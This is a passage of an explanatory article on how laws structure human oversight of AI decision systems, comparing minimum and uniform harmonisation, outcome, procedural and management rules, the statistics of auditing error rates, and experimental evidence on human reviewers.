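# Minimum floors and uniform rules for the oversight of AI across sectors

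## The two choices behind every oversight rule

Laws on the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) require firms and public bodies to ensure that people can check what AI systems do and correct or stop them. They cover software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers, reads medical scans, forecasts crime, steers machinery and assigns work to drivers and couriers. Several lawmakers usually have a say over the same system, such as the European Union (EU) and its 27 member states, or a parliament that passes a general AI law and a ministry that regulates hospitals. Whoever writes a common rule must decide whether the other lawmakers may go beyond it, and whether the rule requires a result or a series of steps. These decisions are separate, though people often treat them as one.

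### Four rules for one courier

Suppose a meal delivery app's fraud software locks a courier's account because two of her deliveries took far longer than the route should have. Both times, the restaurant had sent her on to its other branch. She can't work, no employee has looked at the case, and nobody has told her why her account was locked.

Cases like hers reach regulators. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the ride-hailing company Uber 825 million euros. Its software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings without proper notice or adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has said that it will appeal. It is hard to know how often such suspensions are mistaken. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey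 of platform workers in Texas by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch. Nearly a third of the workers said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared. These are workers' own accounts from one American state, so the exact share is uncertain, but they suggest that wrongful suspensions are not rare.

Suppose the EU wants to protect the courier. It could write any of these rules:

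| | States may go further | No state may go further |
|---|---|---|
| **The rule fixes the result** | Outcome floor: at most one suspension in a hundred may be unjustified. A state may set a lower limit. | Uniform outcome rule: at most one suspension in a hundred may be unjustified. No state may set another limit, higher or lower. |
| **The rule fixes the steps** | Procedural floor: within two weeks of a complaint, a named employee must review the suspension and answer in writing. A state may shorten the time or add steps. | Uniform procedural rule: within two weeks of a complaint, a named employee must review the suspension and answer in writing. No state may ask for more or less. |

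A minimum floor is a common rule that states or sectors may exceed but not undercut. Lawyers call it minimum harmonisation, where harmonisation means replacing differing national rules with a common one. A uniform rule, which lawyers call full or maximum harmonisation, is one that nobody may undercut or exceed. Suppose Portugal's parliament thinks two weeks without income is too long and wants platforms to answer within three days. It can pass that law at once under the procedural floor, but not under the uniform procedural rule, whatever its reasons. Under the uniform rule, a courier in Lisbon waits as long as a courier in Lyon, and the platform can run one review desk for the whole Union.

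An outcome rule sets the required result and leaves the method open. To keep wrongful suspensions below one in a hundred, a platform might hire reviewers, write better fraud software, or stop suspending people on mere suspicion. A procedural rule sets the steps a platform must take, whether or not they improve its decisions. The outcome rule makes a courier less likely to be wrongly suspended, but if she is, it doesn't guarantee her anyone to call. The procedural rule entitles her to a letter from a named person within two weeks, though the letter may repeat the mistake.

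The two choices also interact. If the outcome rule is uniform and covers the whole subject of suspensions, Portugal cannot add a right to human review, because the common rule leaves platforms free to choose their own methods. Platforms then have the discretion, whereas under the procedural floor they have little and the Portuguese parliament has a good deal.

Neither choice determines how strict a rule is. A minimum floor that allows one wrongful suspension in ten thousand would be far stricter than a uniform limit of one in ten. A uniform rule limits what other lawmakers can require, but it does not normally stop a company from treating its couriers better than the law demands, for example by answering them within a day.

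People treat the two choices as one mostly because so many familiar floors, including many in labour law, consist of steps. A floor can also set outcomes, and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), on platform work, does both. It requires platforms to answer a request for review within two weeks, and it forbids them to use automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or endangers their health. The second is an outcome rule, though a vague one, since a court will have to decide what is undue. States may do more for workers than either rule requires, so going further doesn't always mean adding steps.

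The directive also contains a management rule, a type that does not fit neatly under either outcome or procedure. A management rule requires a firm to analyse its own risks, plan controls and document them. Under the directive, platforms must evaluate the risks that their automated systems pose to workers' safety and health, assess whether the safeguards fit those risks, and introduce suitable protective measures. The law prescribes the analysis and lets the firm choose the controls. As with any other type of rule, a lawmaker could make a management rule a floor or make it uniform.

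### Who oversees what

Human oversight means arrangements that let people monitor an AI system, question its output, and override or stop it. It covers quite different jobs, one of which is overseeing a single decision. In the courier's case, an employee could open her file, read the delivery log, phone the restaurant and unlock the account. Such oversight can come before the decision takes effect, as when the law lets only a human suspend a worker, or afterwards, when the worker asks for a review.

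Oversight of a system in use requires looking for patterns across many decisions. Suppose the fraud software locks accounts in one suburb three times as often as elsewhere because its map of that suburb is out of date. Reviewers who see one file at a time might unlock the account of every courier who complains and never notice the pattern, so somebody has to count the locked accounts across cases. The platform work directive therefore obliges platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, together with workers' representatives. The staff who do this must have the authority to override the software, and the law protects them from dismissal for doing their job. An error limit such as one in a hundred makes sense only at this level, since a rate describes many decisions.

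A regulator oversees the firm. It can ask whether the reviewers exist, whether they have the time and authority to disagree with the software, and whether anyone does the counting. One regulator may do this on behalf of many countries. The Dutch authority leads on Uber for the whole EU because the company's European head office is in Amsterdam (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). Its fine may change how Uber treats thousands of drivers, which no single reviewer could do. The process is also slow. The authority examined conduct from 2018 to 2022 and announced the penalty in 2026, too late to restore a weekend's earnings to a driver who had lost them.

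A law that requires "human oversight" without saying what the oversight must achieve can therefore fall short in several ways. A platform may handle complaints diligently without knowing that its software discriminates, or it may commission an excellent statistical audit while a courier waits a month for a reply to a complaint.

### Countries and sectors

AI rules differ between countries in force as much as in content. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that regulate AI but do not host a developer of the most advanced models. It sorts their rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty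 had provisions in at least three areas, so they look similar on paper, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in softer forms such as guidance and strategies, which firms can ignore with fewer consequences.

In the same study, four in five of the bodies in charge had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and duties tended to fall on parties those bodies already regulated, such as platforms and supervised firms. A bank's use of AI thus comes under the rules and habits of bank supervision, and a hospital's under those of medicine. This reliance on existing regulators would help explain why two firms with similar software can face very different duties, although the study covers only one class of AI, and hiring or policing tools may well follow a different pattern.

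The alternative is one text for all sectors. The EU took this approach in its AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI across sectors instead of concentrating on one application (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*). Its high-risk category includes tools for hiring people, detecting exam fraud and predicting criminal offences, as well as AI inside toys, cars and medical devices.

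Oversight means something different in each of these places. A recruiter can take days over an application, but a worker beside a robot arm has a fraction of a second to react and needs a stop button. A radiologist can look at the same scan as the software and form her own opinion, whereas a loan officer has nothing comparable to look at, because nobody yet knows whether the applicant will repay. A rule that gives people two weeks to obtain a review suits the suspended courier but would not help the worker beside the robot arm. The drafter of a cross-sector text can use general words such as "effective" and "appropriate" and leave others to define them, or write specific steps that suit only some uses.

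Whether a rule is a floor can depend on who wants to add to it. A general AI law can be a floor for sector regulators, so that a banking supervisor may demand more of a credit-scoring model than the general law does, and still be uniform for countries. For example, the EU could forbid Portugal to add requirements for AI in medical devices but add some itself in its own law on medical devices.

### Directives, regulations and the treaty articles behind them

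The European Union legislates mainly through regulations and directives, which Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) defines. A regulation is "directly applicable in all Member States", so it binds people and companies without a national law to implement it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Dutch authority enforced against Uber, works this way. A directive binds the states "as to the result to be achieved" but leaves form and methods to them, and they have to turn it into national law, a step called transposition. EUR-Lex, the Union's public database of law, gives the example of working time, where one directive sets mandatory rest periods and a limit on weekly hours, and each state writes its own laws to apply them.

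Until a state has done so, a directive usually does little for the people it is meant to protect. All but four states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for the platform work directive (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can fine governments for such delays. In 2025 it fined Germany 34 million euros over a late law on whistle-blowers (Simet and Bacciarelli). The Court also has the last word on what EU law means, including whether a given rule lets states do more.

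Under Article 288, a directive binds states to a "result", which is whatever the directive orders them to put into their law. This may well be a step, such as a written reply within two weeks, rather than an outcome. Although states write the directive into law themselves, it can forbid them to add anything, so it is not necessarily a floor. Regulations can leave particular points for states to decide, as the GDPR does.

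A better clue is the legal basis. The EU may legislate only where a treaty gives it the power, so each act cites the treaty article on which it rests. The European Union's power over working conditions comes from Article 153 TFEU, under which it may adopt "minimum requirements", and only by directive. The article adds that such requirements shall not prevent a state from keeping or introducing stricter protection, provided that this is compatible with the treaties. A labour rule adopted on this footing is a floor whether or not its drafters would have liked a uniform one. (Pay, the right to strike and the right of association lie outside the article altogether.)

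By contrast, Article 114 TFEU, in the consolidated text of the European Union (2020), lets the Union bring national laws closer together for the sake of the internal market, where goods and services cross borders freely. A state that wants to keep a stricter rule after such a measure must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and justify the rule by major needs such as public health, or by protection of the environment or the working environment. A new national rule faces tighter conditions, since it requires new scientific evidence and a problem specific to that state that arose after the common measure. The Commission has six months, or up to twelve in complex cases, to approve or reject the rule, and if it does not decide in time, the rule counts as approved. Article 114 does not cover the rights and interests of employed persons, so the EU cannot simply use it to make a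 labour protection uniform.

The difference follows from what each article is for. When a common rule aims to protect workers, a state that protects them more serves that aim. When the aim is to let a product approved in one country circulate in all the others, a stricter national rule restores the obstacle that the common rule removed. The preamble of the EU's platform work directive cites Article 153, along with Article 16 on personal data, so Portugal may give its employed couriers an answer in three days. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114, and as Smuha explains, it prevents states from imposing their own restrictions on AI unless the Act explicitly authorises them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a rule of this kind could block legitimate national policy on AI.

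The legal basis does not decide every case, because lawmakers can write a floor under the market article too. They did so in the 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, which expressly lets states protect consumers more strictly. Where a text has no such clause, the Court works out how much freedom states have from its wording, purpose and structure. It did this for the EU's directive on liability for defective products in *Commission des Communautés européennes contre République française* (2002). That directive rested on an older treaty article which, unlike the forerunner of Article 114, did not let states keep or adopt rules that differed from the common ones. The Court found France in breach for letting victims claim for small losses that the directive excluded, even though this made French law more generous to victims.

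## When a rule can fix outcomes and when it must fix steps

A limit of one wrongful suspension in a hundred helps the courier only if someone can identify and count the wrongful suspensions. A two-week deadline is much easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to compare the dates on the letters. Lawyers and economists studied this kind of choice long before anyone regulated AI, mostly by looking at factories, houses and engines.

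### Settling the details before or after

A law can list the substances that factories may not release into a river, or it can forbid them to release "hazardous" substances and leave a court to decide afterwards which substances are hazardous. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) calls the list a rule and the general ban a standard.

A rule about outcomes or steps can fix its requirement in advance or leave it open. "At most one wrongful suspension in a hundred" fixes an outcome, while "no undue pressure on workers" names an outcome whose meaning a court will settle later. "Reply within two weeks" fixes a step, while "meaningful human review" names a step but leaves open what it involves.

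Rules cost more to write than standards because someone has to do the research first. Standards cost more to follow and enforce because every firm must guess how a court will interpret a word like "hazardous", and every court must hold its own inquiry. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, concludes that rules suit conduct that happens often, and standards suit conduct so varied that any one situation rarely arises. A rule is written once but saves money each time someone uses it. In one of Kaplow's examples, many small dry cleaners handle the same fluids and few could work out the effects of dumping them, so it is cheaper for a regulator to study those effects once and publish the permitted methods.

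Like the dry cleaners, employers who buy software to rank CVs are better served by a rule that sets out specific steps. A firm with thirty employees can't work out for itself what counts as effective oversight of a ranking model, and it would be wasteful for ten thousand such firms to each pay for a legal opinion. A general duty is better suited to a one-off system that controls a single steelworks.

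Kaplow's analysis, which concerns law in general, suggests that the pace of change in AI is a weaker objection to precise rules than people often assume. Tax codes are very detailed, and legislatures revise them often. The prospect of revision makes a rule less valuable, but people still benefit from its guidance in the meantime. Kaplow also doubts that lawmakers gain much by waiting for courts to fill in a standard, since a court learns only about the case before it, while a commissioned study could cover many.

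All of this concerns when to write the details, not whether they should describe a result or a method.

### Whether anyone can measure the result

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer took up that choice in 2003, in an article called *Management-Based Regulation*. Their answer depends on whether the regulator can measure results at a reasonable cost, and on whether the regulated firms are alike. Translated into outcome, procedural and management rules, it comes to this:

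| | The firms are alike | The firms differ |
|---|---|---|
| **The regulator can measure results** | Outcome rule or procedural rule | Outcome rule |
| **The regulator cannot measure results** | Procedural rule | Management rule |

A steelworks and a bakery burn different fuels in different furnaces, but a regulator can measure emissions from both chimneys with the same meter and leave the method to the owners. Inspectors can't test every bottle of milk for bacteria, but dairies process milk in much the same way, so the law can require them all to hold it at 72°C for 15 seconds. Where firms are alike and results are measurable, a rule can fix either the outcome or the steps, and lawmakers can choose whichever is cheaper.

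Rules are difficult to write when firms face different hazards and their results are hard to measure. A chemical works may contain hazards that exist in no other plant, so a regulator cannot prescribe one method for every firm. It also learns little from counting explosions, because almost every plant has had none. It therefore orders each firm to study its own risks. Coglianese and Crum (2025) explain in *Leashes, not guardrails* that the firm must also keep its risk plan up to date, and that auditors may inspect it.

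Both conditions are matters of degree, and regulators can misjudge them.

### How each type of rule fails

In the early 1990s New Zealand moved away from prescribed construction methods and towards an outcome rule, to encourage innovation. Under the Building Act 1991 and the code that came into force in January 1993, builders could use "alternative solutions" if tests, expert advice or comparison with approved documents showed that the building would perform as the code required. From the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses became popular. They had no eaves, smooth plastered cladding and often no cavity behind the cladding for water to drain away, and many had frames of untreated timber. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and wind drives the rain into cracks and joints. The trapped water rotted the frames.

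Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that about 42,000 homes built between 1992 and 2008 had this problem, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000, and that repairing them would cost 11.3 billion New Zealand dollars. Layton warns against treating that figure as the cost of the reform. It is in 2008 prices, and building prices had roughly doubled since 1991. It also leaves out the benefits of the new code and whatever would have gone wrong under the old one. Layton thinks the net cost was much lower and does not quite rule out a net gain.

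Whether the outcome rule caused the leaks is disputed. A writer in the trade magazine Building Today argues that none of the leaky buildings complied with the code, so the rule was sound and the checking failed. That may well be right, but it doesn't justify the choice of rule, because a wall breaks a rule about keeping out water only once water gets in, so an inspector at the building site had to predict the result and could not measure it. The thesis *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* adds that building methods had previously changed gradually, by trial and error, and that established institutions had gathered the lessons. The new code displaced those institutions while permitting much bigger changes in technology, and no new ones replaced them. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* also points to weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the code.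 In 2004 New Zealand adopted a more conservative regime that was still based on performance.

By the time somebody had to pay, many builders had gone into liquidation. Every negligent party was liable for the shares of those who could not pay, so local councils that had approved the houses bore a good part of the cost. According to the New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026), a bill that passed its first reading in July would make each party liable only for its own share and require warranties on most new homes. When breaches of an outcome rule come to light years later, victims need a defendant who is still solvent, and lawmakers can't assume that a young software company will be.

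American law limits what may come out of a car's exhaust and lets the manufacturer decide how to stay under the limit. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes how Volkswagen cheated on the test, using software that kept emissions low in the laboratory but let them rise to more than 40 times the limit on the road. The deception lasted nearly seven years. It came out because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*.

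The American regulator had dealt with a similar case in the 1990s, when it alleged that makers of heavy truck engines had programmed them to pass the official test and then pollute more on long drives. The makers contested this but settled for 83 million dollars. Coglianese and Nash put the extra pollution at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths.

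A deployer, meaning the firm or public body that uses an AI system, could do the same without secret software. A platform that knows the inspector always samples the files from March can put its best reviewers on duty that month.

Management rules tend to fail when firms treat them as paperwork. American law required oil companies drilling in the Gulf of Mexico to file spill response plans. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010 while drilling for BP, Associated Press reporters found that BP's plan listed walruses among the wildlife at risk, although none live near the Gulf, and named as an expert a scientist who had died in 2005. The regulator had approved the plan. Coglianese and Crum, who favour management rules, concede that firms may "go through the motions" unless somebody keeps checking on them.

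Firms sometimes take such plans seriously, and there is decent evidence that this makes a difference. In the 1990s fourteen American states passed laws that required factories to review their production processes and to set goals and procedures for using and releasing fewer toxic chemicals. The laws did not specify how, or by how much, factories had to cut their use or releases. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared changes in releases at just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the United States, some subject to such laws and some not. Releases fell more at the plants subject to the laws, and those plants were also more likely to cut pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of state pollution-prevention programmes and a federal act of 1990, also found strong evidence that such measures can affect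 how much factories pollute.

Those are good results for laws that order no reduction at all, but they may overstate the laws' effect. States that pass planning laws may also put pressure on polluters in other ways, and the release figures come from the factories' own reports to a public register, so a plant could look cleaner by reporting less.

### What a regulator of human oversight could count

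A rule about the outcomes of human oversight needs something to count. Each of the three obvious candidates is visible to different people.

| Measure | What it counts | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors missed | Wrong outputs that the reviewer let through | Sometimes the person affected; the deployer, if it re-examines a random sample of files; in medicine, whoever makes a later diagnosis |
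| Wrong overrides | Correct outputs that the reviewer replaced | The deployer can log every override, but only a second reviewer or later events can show which were wrong |
| Reversals on appeal | Decisions that a higher reviewer, ombudsman or court changed | The appeal body and the deployer, and the regulator if the law requires them to report |

Errors that reviewers miss matter most and are the hardest to detect. If a radiologist and her software both overlook a tumour, the patient will probably come back with symptoms. But if a lender's model wrongly refuses a loan and the loan officer agrees, nobody learns that the applicant would have repaid. Similarly, the bank finds out when an officer overrules the model and approves a loan that defaults, but not when she overrules it and refuses a customer who would have repaid.

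Reversals on appeal are the easiest figures to collect and perhaps the most misleading. A low rate may mean that the decisions were good, or that people couldn't find out how to appeal. A firm could also reduce its number of reversals by making appeals tedious.

People can also meet a cap on a single measure in ways that defeat its purpose. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Cary Coglianese describes how American regulators once set a test for medicine bottles that measured only whether children could open them. Manufacturers passed it with bottles that adults could hardly open either, so people left the caps off, which put children at greater risk. A later test covered adults as well. An oversight rule would likewise need to limit both missed errors and wrong overrides. Reviewers could meet a limit on missed errors alone by overriding everything, and a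 limit on wrong overrides alone by never overriding.

Any limit would also have to vary by use. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that general technical standards can prescribe risk management, documentation and logging for all AI, but cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector. A miss rate that people tolerate in online comment moderation would be unacceptable in a diagnostic tool. Bisconti and Galisai would have the general standards define testing methods and each sector set its own thresholds.

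### The arithmetic of checking

If an auditor re-examines n randomly drawn decisions and finds no harmful error, the true rate of harmful error, p, may still be above zero. The chance of finding no error in such a sample is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent, because at any higher rate the auditor would have found an error with more than 95 per cent probability. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

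To show that a system's rate of harmful errors is below one in a thousand, an auditor needs to review about 3,000 decisions and find no harmful errors. A deployer that makes 200 decisions a year needs 15 years to make that many.

| Limit to be shown | Error-free decisions needed | At 200 decisions a year | At 20,000 decisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 18 months | under a week |
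| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 15 years | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 150 years | 18 months |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the auditor spots every error in the sample. An auditor who spots only half of them needs twice as many decisions. The system must also stay the same throughout, and few software products will go 15 years without an update. Finally, the sample must contain no harmful errors. A single one raises the number of decisions needed to about 4,700, which is nearly 24 years' worth at 200 a year. Even a deployer whose true rate is one in two thousand, half what the law allows, would have only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 decisions without an error.

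A regulator could take on the burden of proof and punish only deployers that it can show to be over the limit. Two harmful errors among a year's 200 decisions would be strong evidence, because a deployer that kept to the limit of one in a thousand would have two or more in fewer than one year in fifty. But the test would often miss deployers that are over the limit. A deployer with an error rate of one in a hundred, ten times the limit, would escape punishment in about two years out of five, and one at twice the limit would nearly always escape.

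Pooling makes it quicker to collect enough decisions. If fifty small clinics use the same software and each makes 200 decisions a year, together they reach 3,000 in under four months. But the pooled error rate is an average for the group. One careless clinic with an error rate of one in a hundred could hide among 49 careful ones, and the pooled rate would still be well under one in a thousand. Pooled figures can therefore support an outcome rule for the provider, the party that develops the system and puts it on the market, because the clinics all use its software. They are weak evidence about any one clinic's reviewers.

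A law can hold a deployer to outcomes if it makes thousands of similar decisions a year, if mistakes come to light reasonably soon, and if somebody outside the firm can re-examine a sample. A large delivery platform meets these conditions, since delivery logs and a call to the restaurant will usually show whether a suspension was justified. A national cancer-screening programme may meet them too. Even a bank with many loan applications meets them only for the loans it grants, because mistaken refusals rarely come to light. A company that hires forty people a year does not meet them at all.

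Machinery is a special case because engineers can run as many trials as they want. They don't have to wait for accidents to learn whether a stop button halts a robot arm in time. Even Coglianese and Crum, who are sceptical of uniform performance tests for AI, accept them for narrow functions such as an AI-assisted brake.

### Outcomes in British finance, steps in Californian health insurance

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how banks, insurers and lenders treat their customers, relies on general duties to oversee AI and had no AI-specific rules at the start of 2026. The most important duty, the 2023 Consumer Duty, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Another set of rules makes named senior managers answerable for their part of the business. A lender may therefore oversee its credit model however it likes, as long as its customers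 get suitable products, fair value, clear information and proper support.

The FCA calls this approach focused on outcomes, but the duty sets no numerical limit on a lender's mistaken refusals, such as one in a hundred, so it is what Kaplow calls a standard. Firms must also monitor their own customers' outcomes and be able to show the evidence, which makes much of the regime a management rule in practice. That probably suits the firms the FCA regulates, which range from global banks to brokers with a handful of staff, because most of them could never prove a low error rate.

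In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the House of Commons accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious potential harm. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI and on what senior managers must know about the systems they answer for. The case for such guidance is close to Kaplow's argument about the dry cleaners, because thousands of firms face the same few questions and one authority could answer them once. The FCA has argued that its existing framework already covers AI and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. It has offered firms supervised live testing of their systems, and in January 2026 it set up a review of AI's longer-term effects on retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, one of its executives.

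California took the opposite approach in Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025. Health insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it, and many use software to sort the requests. Under the law, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The law thus requires a human decision where a mistake would hurt the patient, but still lets software approve requests.

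Compliance is easy to check, since an inspector can look for a clinician's name on each denial, but the name does not show how carefully the clinician reviewed the case. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a sorting system to sign off more than 300,000 payment denials over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A doctor working at that speed might well satisfy a rule that requires only a doctor's decision. The California law guards against this to some extent by requiring that the decision rest on the individual patient's record and that insurers periodically review how their tools perform.

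By this arithmetic, each regime's approach would have better suited the firms that the other regulates. Large insurers decide far more than 3,000 requests a year, and California already lets patients take a denial to independent doctors, so the legislature could plausibly have added a limit on the share of denials that those doctors overturn. The limit would have to apply to a random sample of denials, not just to appeals, because patients who give up never reach an independent doctor. Many of the firms under the FCA, meanwhile, are too small for anyone to measure their outcomes and similar enough to follow the same few steps.

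### Whether management rules let firms mark their own work

Coglianese and Crum argue that fixed rules suit AI poorly. AI systems differ in purpose, design and training data, they keep changing, and their possible harms are too many for an outside regulator to list. Developers also know more about their systems than any regulator does. A fixed prohibition can therefore miss its target. If the law bans race as a variable, for example, a model can still discriminate through postcodes, and the ban may stop a developer from using data on race to find the problem. Coglianese and Crum compare fixed rules to guardrails along a road and prefer a leash, which gives a dog room to move but works only while somebody is holding it. Firms would have to document what each system is for, identify how it might fail, test it, monitor it in use and correct it. Coglianese and Crum don't rule out firmer rules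 for particular dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to give a crisis hotline number to a user who asks about self-harm.

An obvious objection to management-based rules is that the firm decides what counts as a risk, chooses the controls and then reports on its own success. Coglianese used to be more guarded about such rules. After reviewing experience with environmental law, Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judged that the results were unlikely to be "significant or reliable enough" to make such strategies the mainstay of environmental protection. Bennear's findings, published two years later, are somewhat more encouraging, but they concern factories whose chemicals can be weighed. The two positions can be reconciled, at least in part. Where a regulator can measure pollution directly, a planning duty is a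 supplement to other rules. Coglianese and Crum claim that many uses of AI allow no such measurement, and that management rules may be the only practical option.

To address the criticism that firms would be grading themselves, they propose audits by regulators or third parties, access to documents and training data, and, for riskier systems, approval of the plan before the firm proceeds. They suggest that an outside review might have helped in Arizona in 2018, when a self-driving test car killed a woman who was crossing a road at night. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not consistently identify her, and the human safety driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. A reviewer might have called for more testing in the dark.

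Auditing a firm's plan is only a partial check. Regulators approved BP's oil spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico even though it listed walruses, which don't live there. An auditor who reads a plan learns whether the firm has one, but if nobody can measure the harm, the auditor can't tell any better than the firm can whether the plan works. Audits become much more useful when the auditor can generate evidence. An auditor with access to the logs can draw a random sample of cases and have independent experts decide them afresh. The auditor can also slip cases with known answers into the reviewers' queue. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real suitcase. Planted cases also let the auditor find errors without waiting years for them to turn up. However, reviewers must not be able to recognise these cases, or they could take extra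 care only when tested, much as Volkswagen's software turned on full emissions controls only when it detected a test.

When backed by such powers, the argument for management rules is convincing for developers, who build very different systems and employ people able to analyse them, but much weaker for most deployers. A clinic or small employer that buys a finished product has neither the staff to write a risk plan nor the data to test one, and would probably copy a template. It is also in a similar position to hundreds of other buyers of the same product, so the better choice under the decision table is a procedural rule that requires a named reviewer, enough time for each case, authority to overrule the software and a deadline for answering complaints. The value of such a rule depends on how well the reviewer can catch mistaken outputs, which researchers have tested in experiments.

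## What required human review achieves

Lawmakers who want to protect people from bad automated decisions usually require a person to take part in them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals from around the world that call for this in the public sector. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and seven require the human contribution to be "meaningful".

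Green thought that none of these would protect people reliably. A human usually already signs the decisions that people protest about, such as those on bail and child welfare, so a ban on fully automated decisions changes nothing there. Where the ban applies, an agency can avoid it by adding a signature. Discretion helps only if people use it well. Police officers in London believed a live facial recognition system's matches three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges often overrule software that scores the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, but mostly to detain people whom it would release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. None of the documents precisely defined "meaningful" review.

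Green also argues that such rules can do harm, because promising a human reviewer reduces objections to software that an agency should not be using at all. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years, as long as they kept their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it may change some sentences, and then it needs to be accurate, which a judge's discretion cannot make it. Requiring human review can also shift blame from the software to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had said himself that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

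It is hard to establish how often review rules keep bad software in use, since nobody can observe what the agencies would have done without them. Some reviewers also do catch errors. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's mistaken scores. Green's remedy allows for such differences by requiring an agency to justify the software in writing, with evidence that its planned form of review works. The agency could not use the software until the public had reviewed and approved that case. Such evidence has to come from experiments, and there are now a good many.

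### Professionals with a fair and a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The participants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job, and decided how much of a lender's money to pay back. The researchers then trained software to predict these results. One version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. A "fair" version did not use gender or nationality.

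Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone, some with the fair software and some with the discriminatory version. The researchers told the last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate. All participants were paid according to how well one of the applicants they chose had actually performed.

The professionals followed the discriminatory software as readily as the fair software. Even when the software clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. Professionals who decided without software somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair software and became a preference for men with the discriminatory software. The fair software did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals overrode the software partly to suit their own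 preferences, so they added their own bias without removing the software's.

Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The interviewees asked for guidance on when to override the software and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends moving from individual overseers to a wider system that also monitors results.

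The experiment is a limited test of oversight. The stakes were a few euros, and the professionals were choosing applicants with advice rather than checking finished decisions. Nobody asked them to look for discrimination, and 12 pairs were unlikely to reveal it. The payment also gave participants a reason to follow the discriminatory software, because it predicted results more accurately, at about 91 per cent compared with 85. Many recruiters work under a similar incentive, which if anything makes the result more relevant to them.

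### Whether a person and a machine beat the machine alone

A rule that adds a reviewer to an AI system assumes that the two together do better than the system alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

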